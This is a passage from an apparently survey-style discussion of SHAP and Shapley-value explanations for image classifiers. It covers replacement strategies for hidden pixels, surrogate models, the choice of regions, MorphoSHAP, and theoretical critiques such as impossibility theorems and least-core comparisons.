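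Marginal sampling measures the average effect of the visible pixels when the rest of the picture is unrelated to them. The network's inputs are composite images, in which a dog's head may sit on part of a car. The result also depends on which background images the analyst picked and how many.

Conditional sampling measures the score one should expect after seeing only the visible regions. In principle it never shows the network an impossible picture, but it requires the distribution of photographs, which nobody knows. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the training images as that distribution gives every region the same credit, whatever the network does. Hardly any two photographs share an exact patch, so as soon as one region is visible, the only match is the photograph itself. The first region to enter therefore gets the whole difference between the photograph's score and the average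 training score, and averaging over orders divides that difference equally. If the average training score were 0, the head, body and grass would get 2 each. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the credits then depend on how near a match must be.

Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when the features are independent. The two will differ in photographs, where a dog's head, for example, usually appears with a dog's body.

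### Masked images unlike any training image

Most rules for replacing hidden pixels make the network score images unlike those it was trained on. Jain and colleagues tested the effect on a ResNet-50 by covering parts of ImageNet photographs with black 16-by-16-pixel patches. The network labelled a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. When they hid a random half of every test image, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They named this effect missingness bias.

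The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares rather than to the loss of important evidence. Its predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues hid the least important patches first, and with a quarter of the image covered, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original one.

This matters for Shapley values because about half of each region's credit comes from images with most of their regions hidden. A bias that depends only on how many regions are visible doesn't change the ranking. If masking shifts the dog logit by $h(|S|)$, where $|S|$ is the number of visible regions, then by linearity and symmetry each region's credit changes by the same amount, $(h(n)-h(0))/n$. A bias can distort the ranking when it depends on which regions are hidden, for example when certain arrangements of squares look like a crossword.

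Jain and colleagues found signs that the choice of fill colour can make explanations unreliable. They explained a ResNet's predictions with LIME using eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed hardly more than random ones would. When they covered the top-ranked regions to see how soon the prediction changed, random rankings did about as well as LIME's. SHAP uses the same kinds of masked images, so it probably has the same problem, but these tests don't show how large the problem is for SHAP.

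A vision transformer can omit hidden patches instead of filling them. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches, a small transformer kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. Its explanations agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but only because dropping a patch involves no colour. On the covering test, which is better evidence, the transformer's own explanations did better than random ones and those made for other networks. Jain and colleagues saw no need to retrain the transformer, but Covert and colleagues retrained theirs for ViT Shapley.

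Convolutional networks like the ResNet cannot skip patches. Jain and colleagues retrained one on images with a random half of the patches hidden, and hiding patches then changed its predictions much less often. As with HarsanyiNet, the map explains the retrained network, so developers would have to deploy that network instead of the original.

Choosing the replacement values more carefully may also help. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) replace hidden image regions with average values, acknowledge that this can introduce bias, and point to a method that learns better values from the network.

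### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional sampling would avoid unnatural images, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) used it to define SHAP. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated these by assuming independent features, which amounts to marginal sampling. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was itself the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

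Their main example has two features that always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a model that uses only the first. For an image version, suppose half of the photographs in a dataset show dogs. Every dog photograph has a red marker in both top corners, and no other photograph has a marker. The network uses only the top left corner, and its score is 1 if a marker is there and 0 otherwise.

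Under marginal sampling, revealing the right marker never changes the expected score, so it gets 0 and the left marker gets ½. Under conditional sampling, revealing the right marker alone raises the expected score from ½ to 1, because the left marker must then be there too. Each marker adds ½ when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so each gets ¼, and half of the credit goes to pixels that the network ignores.

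This is consistent with the null player axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function $v$, and the right marker changes $v$. The axioms hold for the conditional game but don't guarantee anything about which pixels the network uses. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish between the marker in the world and the pixels fed into the network. An explanation should show what happens when we set some of those pixels by hand and let the rest vary as usual, and marginal sampling computes this.

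The effect also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available variables. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in a check for discrimination, such credit would make a model seem to use a feature it does not use.

Defenders of conditional values want the same effect for a similar purpose. A bank can remove a sensitive feature from its model and still discriminate through features correlated with it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports that conditional values can detect this hidden dependence in census data on income.

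Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the use. Marginal values are true to the model, and conditional values are true to the data. They illustrate each claim with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional values. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the marginal value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the score falls when the feature's value $x_i$ is replaced by its average $\mu_i$.

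The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values identified more of the 40, because those values also gave credit to the dropped genes. When Chen and colleagues tried a model that spreads its weights over similar genes, marginal values could share the credit too. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to train a different model than to change the explanation.

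Someone studying bone X-rays to find out where a disease shows up might want conditional values, but someone repairing the dog classifier needs marginal ones, because a conditional map would lead them to the right-hand marker, and erasing it would change nothing. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explanations are of the second kind. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard and does not consider marginal ones.

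The markers also show a drawback of marginal values. Separating the two corners requires giving the network a dog photograph with only one marker, and the data contain no such photograph. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that labels any image with many random black pixels as "dog". This rule doesn't affect predictions on ordinary photographs, but it could strongly change a SHAP map, so someone could build it in deliberately to manipulate the explanations. Yeh and colleagues find that conditional values can be manipulated in a similar way.

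### Surrogates and the network they explain

A surrogate makes the conditional game affordable. It is a second network $g$ that sees a masked image and learns to predict the score that the original network $f$ gives to the complete one. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,S,y}\,\bigl|f_y(x)-g_y(x_S)\bigr|^2 .$$

Many complete images could share the same visible regions, and $g$ must give one score for all of them. The score with the smallest squared error is the average of their scores, which is the conditional expectation. Each coalition then needs only one run of $g$, whereas sampling the hidden contents might need 10 to 100 runs of $f$. A network trained on masked images, as in FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, is also less likely to classify an image with blacked-out squares as a crossword.

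With the surrogate, SHAP still assigns credit to pixels that $f$ ignores. Given only the right-hand marker, the surrogate predicts a high dog score because $f$ gave a high score to every training image with that marker. The map shows what each region can predict about the network's output, which may differ from how the network uses that region.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the best fit to a finite set of training images is the game that Sundararajan and Najmi warned about, in which all regions of a typical photograph get equal credit. The maps of FastSHAP and ViT Shapley are not uniform, so real surrogates evidently don't reach that fit. They generalise from similar images in a way that depends on their architecture and on when training stops, so the credits depend on those choices too.

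Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the surrogate learns only from the scores that $f$ gives to complete training images. Two networks could give the same scores to all of those images and quite different scores to other inputs. They would still have the same surrogate and the same maps, so the maps could not show how the networks differ.

The tests so far do little to settle how missing pixels should be handled. In the FastSHAP experiments, Kernel SHAP did better with the surrogate than with pixels set to zero, but the network used to evaluate the maps had also been trained on incomplete images, which may have favoured the surrogate. Yeh and colleagues propose a different value function, the Joint Baseline, which depends on both the network's output and the probability of the masked image. This reduces the influence of unrealistic inputs, but it requires estimating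 that probability.

### What counts as a player

The analyst also decides which parts of the picture receive credit. If the head and body form one player, the dog gets 5 and the grass gets 1. If a superpixel instead combines the head with the grass, that region gets 4.5, the body gets 1.5, and the map colours the grass as deeply as the head. The Shapley values are exact in both cases. The choice of region tree affects Owen values in a similar way.

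Single pixels avoid such mergers, but there are too many of them, and hiding one rarely changes the classifier's output. Square patches are easy to handle and suit vision transformers, but the grid may cut through the dog's face. Superpixels follow visible edges but can also split an object or join it to its surroundings.

The regions can also be whole objects. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) uses one program to find the objects in a photograph and another to trace their outlines. The models under study answer questions about images in words, so the value of a coalition is how similar the answer is to the original when the other objects are hidden.

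This revealed a link between players and replacement. Covering an object along its exact outline leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognise it. Covering it with a rectangle removes the silhouette but often hides parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt therefore used a rectangle that leaves those neighbours visible. He tested the three masks on questions that each concerned one object in the photograph, and counted how often that object ranked first:

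| Mask | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | LLaVA 1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact outline | 57.6% | 59.6% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| Rectangle | 53.2% | 58.1% | 43.9% | 50.8% |
| Rectangle that spares neighbours | 60.6% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 52.7% |

Always choosing the most central object would have succeeded 37.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o, not what each model used. The models tested were not image classifiers, but replacing a superpixel that closely follows the outline of a dog's head could also leave a revealing silhouette in a classifier's input.

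### MorphoSHAP

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) is mainly about the choice of players. Its players are shapes, found by comparing each pixel's brightness with a series of thresholds. At every threshold, connected bright areas and connected dark areas become candidate shapes, with any holes filled in. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. The method drops a shape if it overlaps too much with shapes already chosen, fills hidden shapes with mid-grey, and estimates the credits with Kernel SHAP.

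It then labels each shape by size and geometry, so it can produce sentences such as "The prediction is mainly supported by a large complex structure". The labels can also be compared across images, for example to see whether a class tends to depend on small circles.

In this game, pixels that belong to no shape always stay visible. If the lawn is among them, every coalition contains the grass, and the head, body and grass get 3, 2 and 0, as they did with blurring. Nested shapes can also give credit to pixels the network ignores. Suppose a network needs only the dog's eye, and both the eye and the whole head are shapes. Showing either one reveals the eye, so each gets half of the credit. The map gives each pixel the sum of the credits of all shapes that contain it, so the eye gets 1 and the rest of the head gets ½.

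Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods on photographs, galaxies, satellite images, birds on misleading backgrounds and tissue samples. One comparison ran Kernel SHAP on two other kinds of region. SLIC produced 50 superpixels of similar colour, while Otsu's method split the image at a single brightness threshold into a light and a dark part. The scores are averages over three networks:

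| Dataset | Insertion: SLIC | Otsu | MorphoSHAP | Deletion: SLIC | Otsu | MorphoSHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.736 | 0.553 | 0.876 | 0.223 | 0.406 | 0.126 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.876 | 0.138 | 0.280 | 0.116 |
| EuroSAT | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.885 | 0.364 | 0.492 | 0.116 |
| Waterbirds | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.889 | 0.337 | 0.591 | 0.257 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.445 | 0.407 | 0.820 | 0.157 | 0.377 | 0.144 |

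Otsu regions did worse than SLIC regions on both scores for every dataset. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the two Otsu regions form only four coalitions, so Kernel SHAP can compute their values exactly, whereas the SLIC values were estimated from 1,024 coalitions. MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four datasets and the best deletion score on three. ShapBPT beat it on insertion for Waterbirds and on deletion for Galaxy10 and TissueMNIST.

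However, each method added and removed its own units. A single shape can cover a third of the picture, so one step may restore most of the class score. The Otsu curve has only one point between the covered and the full image, and if straight lines join the points, its deletion score cannot fall below a quarter of the full image's probability. The table therefore shows that the choice of players strongly affects these scores, but it is weak evidence that shapes are the best choice.

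Prabhakaran and colleagues also varied one setting of MorphoSHAP at a time on 200 images:

| Setting varied | Range of insertion scores | Range of deletion scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget, from 32 to 4,096 coalitions | 0.871–0.875 | 0.244–0.264 |
| Allowed overlap of shapes, from 10 to 90% | 0.854–0.902 | 0.213–0.255 |
| Replacement, six kinds | 0.786–0.882 | 0.186–0.337 |
| Number and spacing of size levels | 0.737–0.898 | 0.194–0.455 |

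Making the budget 128 times as large hardly changed the scores, but changing the replacement or the size level changed them a lot. This is the most direct support for the view that the choice of regions and replacement pixels matters more than the estimator. Black was the worst replacement on both scores, which Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute mainly to the unnatural satellite images it produces.

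The comparison is less decisive than it looks. MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per photograph and Kernel SHAP with SLIC took 0.82, although both had the same budget, which suggests that many of the shape games involve very few shapes. Seven shapes, for instance, form only 128 coalitions, and a larger budget cannot improve values that are already exact. The budget would matter far more with 196 patches. The replacement colour also affects the test, which fills removed shapes with the same colour. Both scores were lower with white than with grey, so the class probabilities probably fell along the whole curve, whatever the quality of the ranking.

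The paper also contradicts itself about the size levels. It describes them as labels the method attaches after finding the shapes, in which case they could not affect the scores, but elsewhere it says they determine which shapes the method extracts. It also calls the results stable when settings change, although using four levels instead of eight cut the insertion score from 0.875 to 0.737.

The verbal descriptions need similar caution. On 493 traffic signs with known shapes, the method found and correctly named the shape 74 percent of the time. The paper gives two different figures for the share of street signs where rectangles dominate, 46 percent in one place and 10 percent in a table.

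In the user study, 43 people saw the part of a photograph that a method had marked as most important and chose the object's name from four options or "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. They then saw the whole photograph with four heat maps and picked the one or two that explained it best.

| Method | Correct guesses | Share of preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
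| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Partition SHAP | 81.6% | not stated |

Correct guesses differed significantly across the methods overall, but that test does not show which methods differ, and GradCAM had the highest score. Prabhakaran and colleagues also say that MorphoSHAP was the easiest to use because people decided fastest with it, at a median of 6.78 seconds, but their analysis found no significant difference in decision times. Participants clearly preferred MorphoSHAP, but as in the ShapBPT study, they were judging how the maps looked.

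## The case that Shapley values do not describe a model's reasoning

Some critics would object to a SHAP map even if everyone agreed on the regions and replacement pixels and every value were computed exactly. Most of them claim that Shapley values misrepresent how the class score depends on the image. A separate claim is that values assigned to parts of the input, however accurate, cannot reveal the computation inside the network. Defenders of SHAP dispute the first claim but can accept the second.

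### One number for many comparisons

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that a Shapley value is not an answer to the questions people ask about a model. They rely on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. Each marginal contribution is a contrast of this kind, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging them all gives a sensible summary.

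In the dog game, the head adds between 2 and 4, depending on what else is visible. It adds 2 when the rest of the photograph is visible, so 2 is what would be lost if a fence hid the dog's head. It adds 4 when nothing else is visible. The head's credit of 3.17 therefore measures neither the effect of hiding the head nor the effect of showing it alone.

Miller also found that people prefer some contrasts to others. Kumar and colleagues repeat an example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they carry either of two mutations. The temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues think splitting the credit among all three causes conflicts with this preference, but the conflict is milder than they suggest. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature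 and 1/6 for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first.

The Shapley average is a worse guide to changing a prediction. One of their examples is a model with a single input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's average score is 0 and an input of $x=1$ scores 2, so the input gets a credit of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum, but a user might conclude from the credit that a larger $x$ would raise it.

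In another example, the model multiplies independent inputs that each average 0. Hiding any of them brings the expected product to 0, so they all get equal credit, whatever their values. If the inputs are 10 and 1, each gets a credit of 5. Raising the 10 by one gives a product of 11 and raising the 1 by one gives 20, but the equal credits don't reflect this difference.

The best reply is that the Shapley values in both examples correctly describe the effect of removal. Replacing either factor with its average makes the product zero, so there is no reason to favour one of them, and the input $x=1$ does score 2 more than the average. On this reading, which Kumar and colleagues discuss themselves, a SHAP explanation shows only why an image gets its score rather than the replacement's score. With a grey replacement that comparison is definite, though few people looking at a photograph of a dog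 want to know why it scores differently from a grey image. With marginal sampling, the comparison is with an average score that may not belong to any image.

Two studies that Kumar and colleagues cite suggest that readers have other questions in mind. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both results count against the idea that a reader can use SHAP values without knowing exactly what they average, though neither shows that the values are wrong.

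Kumar and colleagues also object that marginal and conditional value functions each have serious flaws, which leaves an analyst with no good choice. Yeh and colleagues answer this objection by proposing axioms for the value function and proving that only their Joint Baseline satisfies them. That may settle which value function to use, but the resulting Shapley value is still an average over all coalitions.

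### Credit for a feature that cannot change the prediction

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared SHAP's estimates with exact Shapley values on a class of Boolean circuits that allows fast exact calculation. The estimates and exact values almost never ranked the features in the same order. Huang and Marques-Silva saw a worse problem in the exact values, which could give more credit to a feature with no bearing on a prediction than to a feature that decided it.

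The argument uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

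Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case with only two features. In terms of images, let each feature be a corner of the picture that may contain a marker:

| Left marker | Right marker | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| present | present | 1 |
| present | absent | 1 |
| absent | present | 1.5 |
| absent | absent | −0.5 |

The image being explained has both markers. The score is 1 whenever the left marker is present, whatever the right corner contains. The left marker is therefore the only abductive explanation, and the right marker is irrelevant.

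To compute the Shapley values, assume that a hidden corner is equally likely to contain a marker or not. The expected score is 0.75 with both corners hidden, 1 with only the left visible, 1.25 with only the right visible and 1 with both visible. The left marker adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and −0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0. The right marker adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.25. Using a fixed replacement for hidden corners, as is common for images, does not correct this. If the software fills them with plain background, the left marker gets 0.5 and the irrelevant right marker gets 1.

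Later papers generalise the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs such cases for Boolean functions of $n$ variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest credit in absolute terms. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often the problem occurs in image networks trained on photographs.

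A defender of Shapley values can answer that the right marker does affect the network, since it moves the score from −0.5 to 1.5 when the left marker is missing. A Shapley value counts this change because it measures how the score builds up from the replacement image, while relevance concerns what holds the present prediction in place. Both are reasonable things to study, and a logically irrelevant feature can still influence the score. The left marker's zero is harder to defend because it would mislead a reader into thinking that the network ignores that corner. Removing the left marker changes the score from 1 to 1.5, and its Shapley value is zero only because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

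Relevance also has a weakness when applied to photographs, because it requires a guarantee over every possible content of the other regions. Létoffé and colleagues link relevance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a network's prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of features whose alteration can change the prediction. If a suitable pattern painted on any single patch could change the label "dog", every patch of the photograph would be relevant, including the lawn as well as the dog's head.

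Huang and Marques-Silva have since narrowed their claim. In 2023 they blamed the use of Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame only the value function and propose new ones. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a value function modelled on voting games, in which a coalition scores 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. With two markers, the left one gets 1 and the right one 0, as their notion of relevance requires. The correction works for small models with a few discrete features, but it could produce a uniform map for a deep image classifier. If changing any single patch of a photograph could change the label, only the complete set of patches is sufficient, so every patch would get the same credit. The corrected scores are also Shapley values, so the dispute is now about how to define the game.

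### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a general theorem rather than individual counterexamples. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and here it means that the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution, such as the training data. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit that its own function would give it.

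The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, like the brightness of a pixel, and that the baseline distribution includes values some distance from the current one. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

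The theorem is about small changes to a feature. A user might want to know whether the score rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter, or whether it reacts at all. A one-pixel example shows why the credit may not help. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, with baseline values spread evenly over that range, and let the pixel have a brightness of 0.9. Two networks give the scores below, with straight lines in between:

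| Brightness | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Brightening the pixel raises network A's score and lowers network B's. Both networks score 0.9 at the pixel's current value and 0.4 on average, so the pixel's SHAP value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever a network does near the current value, changing its scores far from that value can give the pixel any SHAP value.

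Now suppose a user looks at the credit and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the other is true, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

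Tossing a coin scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that SHAP offers no better guarantee than guessing across all the models in the class, not that it is wrong half the time on the networks people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two results on typical performance. For the models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with certain baselines and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the credit disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 10 pixels in each of 20 test images, they changed the pixel by up to 10 percent of its range and tried to predict the effect from its credit. Predictions based on SHAP were close to random guessing, both for the direction of the effect and for whether the output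 was unusually sensitive to the pixel.

The image experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because plain gradients and LIME did no better, even though a gradient gives the direction of any sufficiently small change exactly. The test also concerned single pixels, while the SHAP software estimated each pixel's credit by hiding whole groups of pixels. And people don't normally read a SHAP map as a prediction of what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

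The theorem does not rule out SHAP being informative about other questions. For example, if a user asks what happens when the replacement covers a region, the change is no longer small, and the assumption that the baseline lies outside the range of interest fails. Training may also produce networks that behave more regularly than the theorem assumes, but someone would have to show which regularities make the credits reliable.

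Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the question to the network directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, one can change it at random $n$ times and watch the score. Suppose the score cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of brightness, and the user cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The test then never raises a false alarm, and it detects such a pixel with a probability of at least

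$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five evaluations give a probability of 92 percent. But for ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This brute-force test therefore suits questions about a few pixels but is impractical for a whole photograph.

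Another response keeps the Shapley average but uses only inputs close to the image. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) fills hidden features with small random variations of their actual values and uses the variance of the output as the value of a coalition. A feature gets credit if fixing it reduces this variance. The network's behaviour far from the image therefore has little effect on the credits. The theorem does not cover this method, because the credits add up to a change in variance rather than a difference in scores. But near a brightness of 0.9, networks A and B have slopes of 1 and −1, so their outputs have the same variance. VARSHAP could distinguish either network from one whose score stays flat, but it could not show which network's score rises with brightness.

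### A region that helps at first and harms at the end

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that an average can hide the comparison that matters most. Their evidence is contextual distractors, which can receive positive credit although they lower the class score of the complete image. Suppose a cat photograph has three players, the cat's head, its body and a red marker that the network associates with dogs. The marker changes the cat score by 2 when both parts of the cat are covered, by 0 on average when one part is visible, and by −1 when both are. Each size of context has equal weight, so the marker's Shapley value is $(2+0-1)/3=1/3$. The map shows this positive credit in red, although erasing the marker from the full photograph would raise the cat score by 1.

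Nagarajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the least core, a different solution from game theory. It is easiest to picture with a company's employees again. A division of the profit is stable if no group could earn more by leaving together than its members receive now. Often no division is stable, so the least core lets every group fall short by the same amount $\varepsilon$ and makes that amount as small as possible:

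$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S.$$

To see what this does to the marker, give the cat game these logits:

| Visible players | Cat logit |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| marker | 2 |
| head, or body | 3 |
| head and marker, or body and marker | 3 |
| head and body | 6 |
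| all three | 5 |

The marker alone scores 2, so it must get at least $2-\varepsilon$. The head and body together score 6 without it, so they must get at least $6-\varepsilon$. The total is 5, which leaves at most $\varepsilon-1$ for the marker. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies both conditions is 1.5, which gives the marker 0.5. In this game, the least core gives this distractor more credit than the Shapley value does.

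The order reverses if the head and the body each score 1 alone instead of 3. The marker then adds 2 to either one, which raises its Shapley value to $(2+2-1)/3=1$ but leaves its least-core credit at 0.5.

The difference matters for the main theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues. It assumes that the distractor's average contribution never increases as more of the image becomes visible. The Shapley value then exceeds the least-core credit by at least

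$$\phi_D-r_m-\varepsilon^*,$$

where $\phi_D$ is the distractor's Shapley value, $r_m$ its contribution to the otherwise complete image and $\varepsilon^*$ the smallest possible shortfall. This comes to −1/6 in the original cat game, which guarantees nothing, and to 0.5 in the altered one. If the covered image scores 0, $\varepsilon^*$ is at least half the drop from the distractor's first contribution to its last. A steady decline across context sizes therefore never produces a guaranteed gap. The distractor has to stay helpful through most contexts and turn harmful late.

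The experiments measure how large the gap is in practice. In the red-marker dataset, 30 percent of the cat images had the marker. Nagarajan and colleagues selected 100 of them for each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In every selected image, the marker raised the cat logit on average in the fifth of the sampled contexts with the lowest cat logit and lowered it in the fifth with the highest. The mean changes were 0.351 and −0.373 for the ResNet, and 0.917 and −1.331 for the transformer. On the 74 and 80 images where the marker covered at least 40 percent of some patch, the average credit per marker patch was:

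| Network | Shapley value | Least core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Vision transformer | 0.419 | −0.221 |

A second experiment used Salient ImageNet, in which human annotators have marked visual features as part of the main object or as spurious. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for spurious regions that helped in weak contexts and harmed in strong ones. They found 354 for the ResNet and 108 for the transformer, and compared them with 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the score but did not change from helpful to harmful. The table gives the average credit of a whole region:

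| Regions | Network | Shapley value | Least core | Shapley value higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| Distractors | Vision transformer | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| Random regions | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| Random regions | Vision transformer | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a picture that already showed most of the stove lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core credit was 0.85.

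These numbers support the objection to Shapley values better than they support the proposed alternative. They show that a region can have a clearly positive Shapley value even though it lowers the score whenever the rest of the evidence is strong. They do not measure how common this is, because Nagarajan and colleagues chose regions that fit this pattern. The sampled contexts were also mostly incomplete images, so removing one of these regions from the full photograph might not raise the score.

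The least core also gives the natural distractors positive credit on average, so a reader could not tell from its map that they do harm. Nor did the calculation really test the theorem, because the constraint that penalises a distractor concerns the full image without it. Nagarajan and colleagues sampled coalitions by including each patch with a probability of one half, then added only the covered image and the full image. With 49 or 64 patches, such a sample will practically never contain the full image minus one region.

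They also changed how much weight the average gives to contexts of different sizes. For the ResNet, when each other patch was visible with probability 0.2, the marker's credit as a single player was 0.457 above its least-core credit. At probability 0.8, it was 0.145 below. A positive credit for a distractor therefore depends largely on how much weight nearly blank images get. The Shapley value's equal weights follow from its axioms, but those axioms give no special status to the complete image, which is the one a user sees. A defender can concede this and reply that it takes little extra computation to run occlusion on the region as well and report the result next to the credit.

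### Input credit and internal computation

All these objections treat the network as a function from images to scores, but "reasoning" also suggests the intermediate steps by which the network computes a score. Shapley values cannot show those steps, because they are calculated only from the scores of masked images. If two networks give the same score to every masked image, their exact SHAP maps are identical, even if their intermediate steps differ.

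For example, let a score be 1 if exactly one of two corners has a marker and 0 otherwise. One network might have a unit that responds when only the left corner has a marker and another that responds when only the right corner does, and add their outputs. A second network might have a unit that responds to any marker and another that responds only when both corners have one, and subtract the second unit's output from the first's. An engineer who wanted to switch off the response to two markers would find a unit for it in the second network but not in the first, and the maps would not show this difference.

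A map also shows where the evidence is, but not what the network detected there. The head's credit of 3.17 in the dog game could come from the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the nose. To tell these apart, someone would have to change the texture while keeping the shape, or examine the units inside the network. Credits can even hide differences in the output itself. The face detector that needs only one eye gets the same map as the one that needs both.

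Defenders of SHAP have little reason to dispute this, because SHAP is deliberately defined without reference to the model's internals. That is why the same method can explain a decision tree and a vision transformer. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP do use the network's layers, but only to approximate Shapley values faster. HarsanyiNet comes closest to an exception because it has units that represent groups of image regions, but its map still shows only each region's total Shapley value, not which groups that value came from.

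## How much SHAP maps change when they are computed again

The objections in the previous section apply even to exact Shapley values. Most users have only estimates, and some find that the top features change when they run the software again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects with high confidence. In the first explanation, the top features are her savings, employment history and credit duration. In a second run, with the same model and data, they are her checking account, existing credit lines and credit history. Alice is fictional, but the explanations come from a neural network trained on German credit records.

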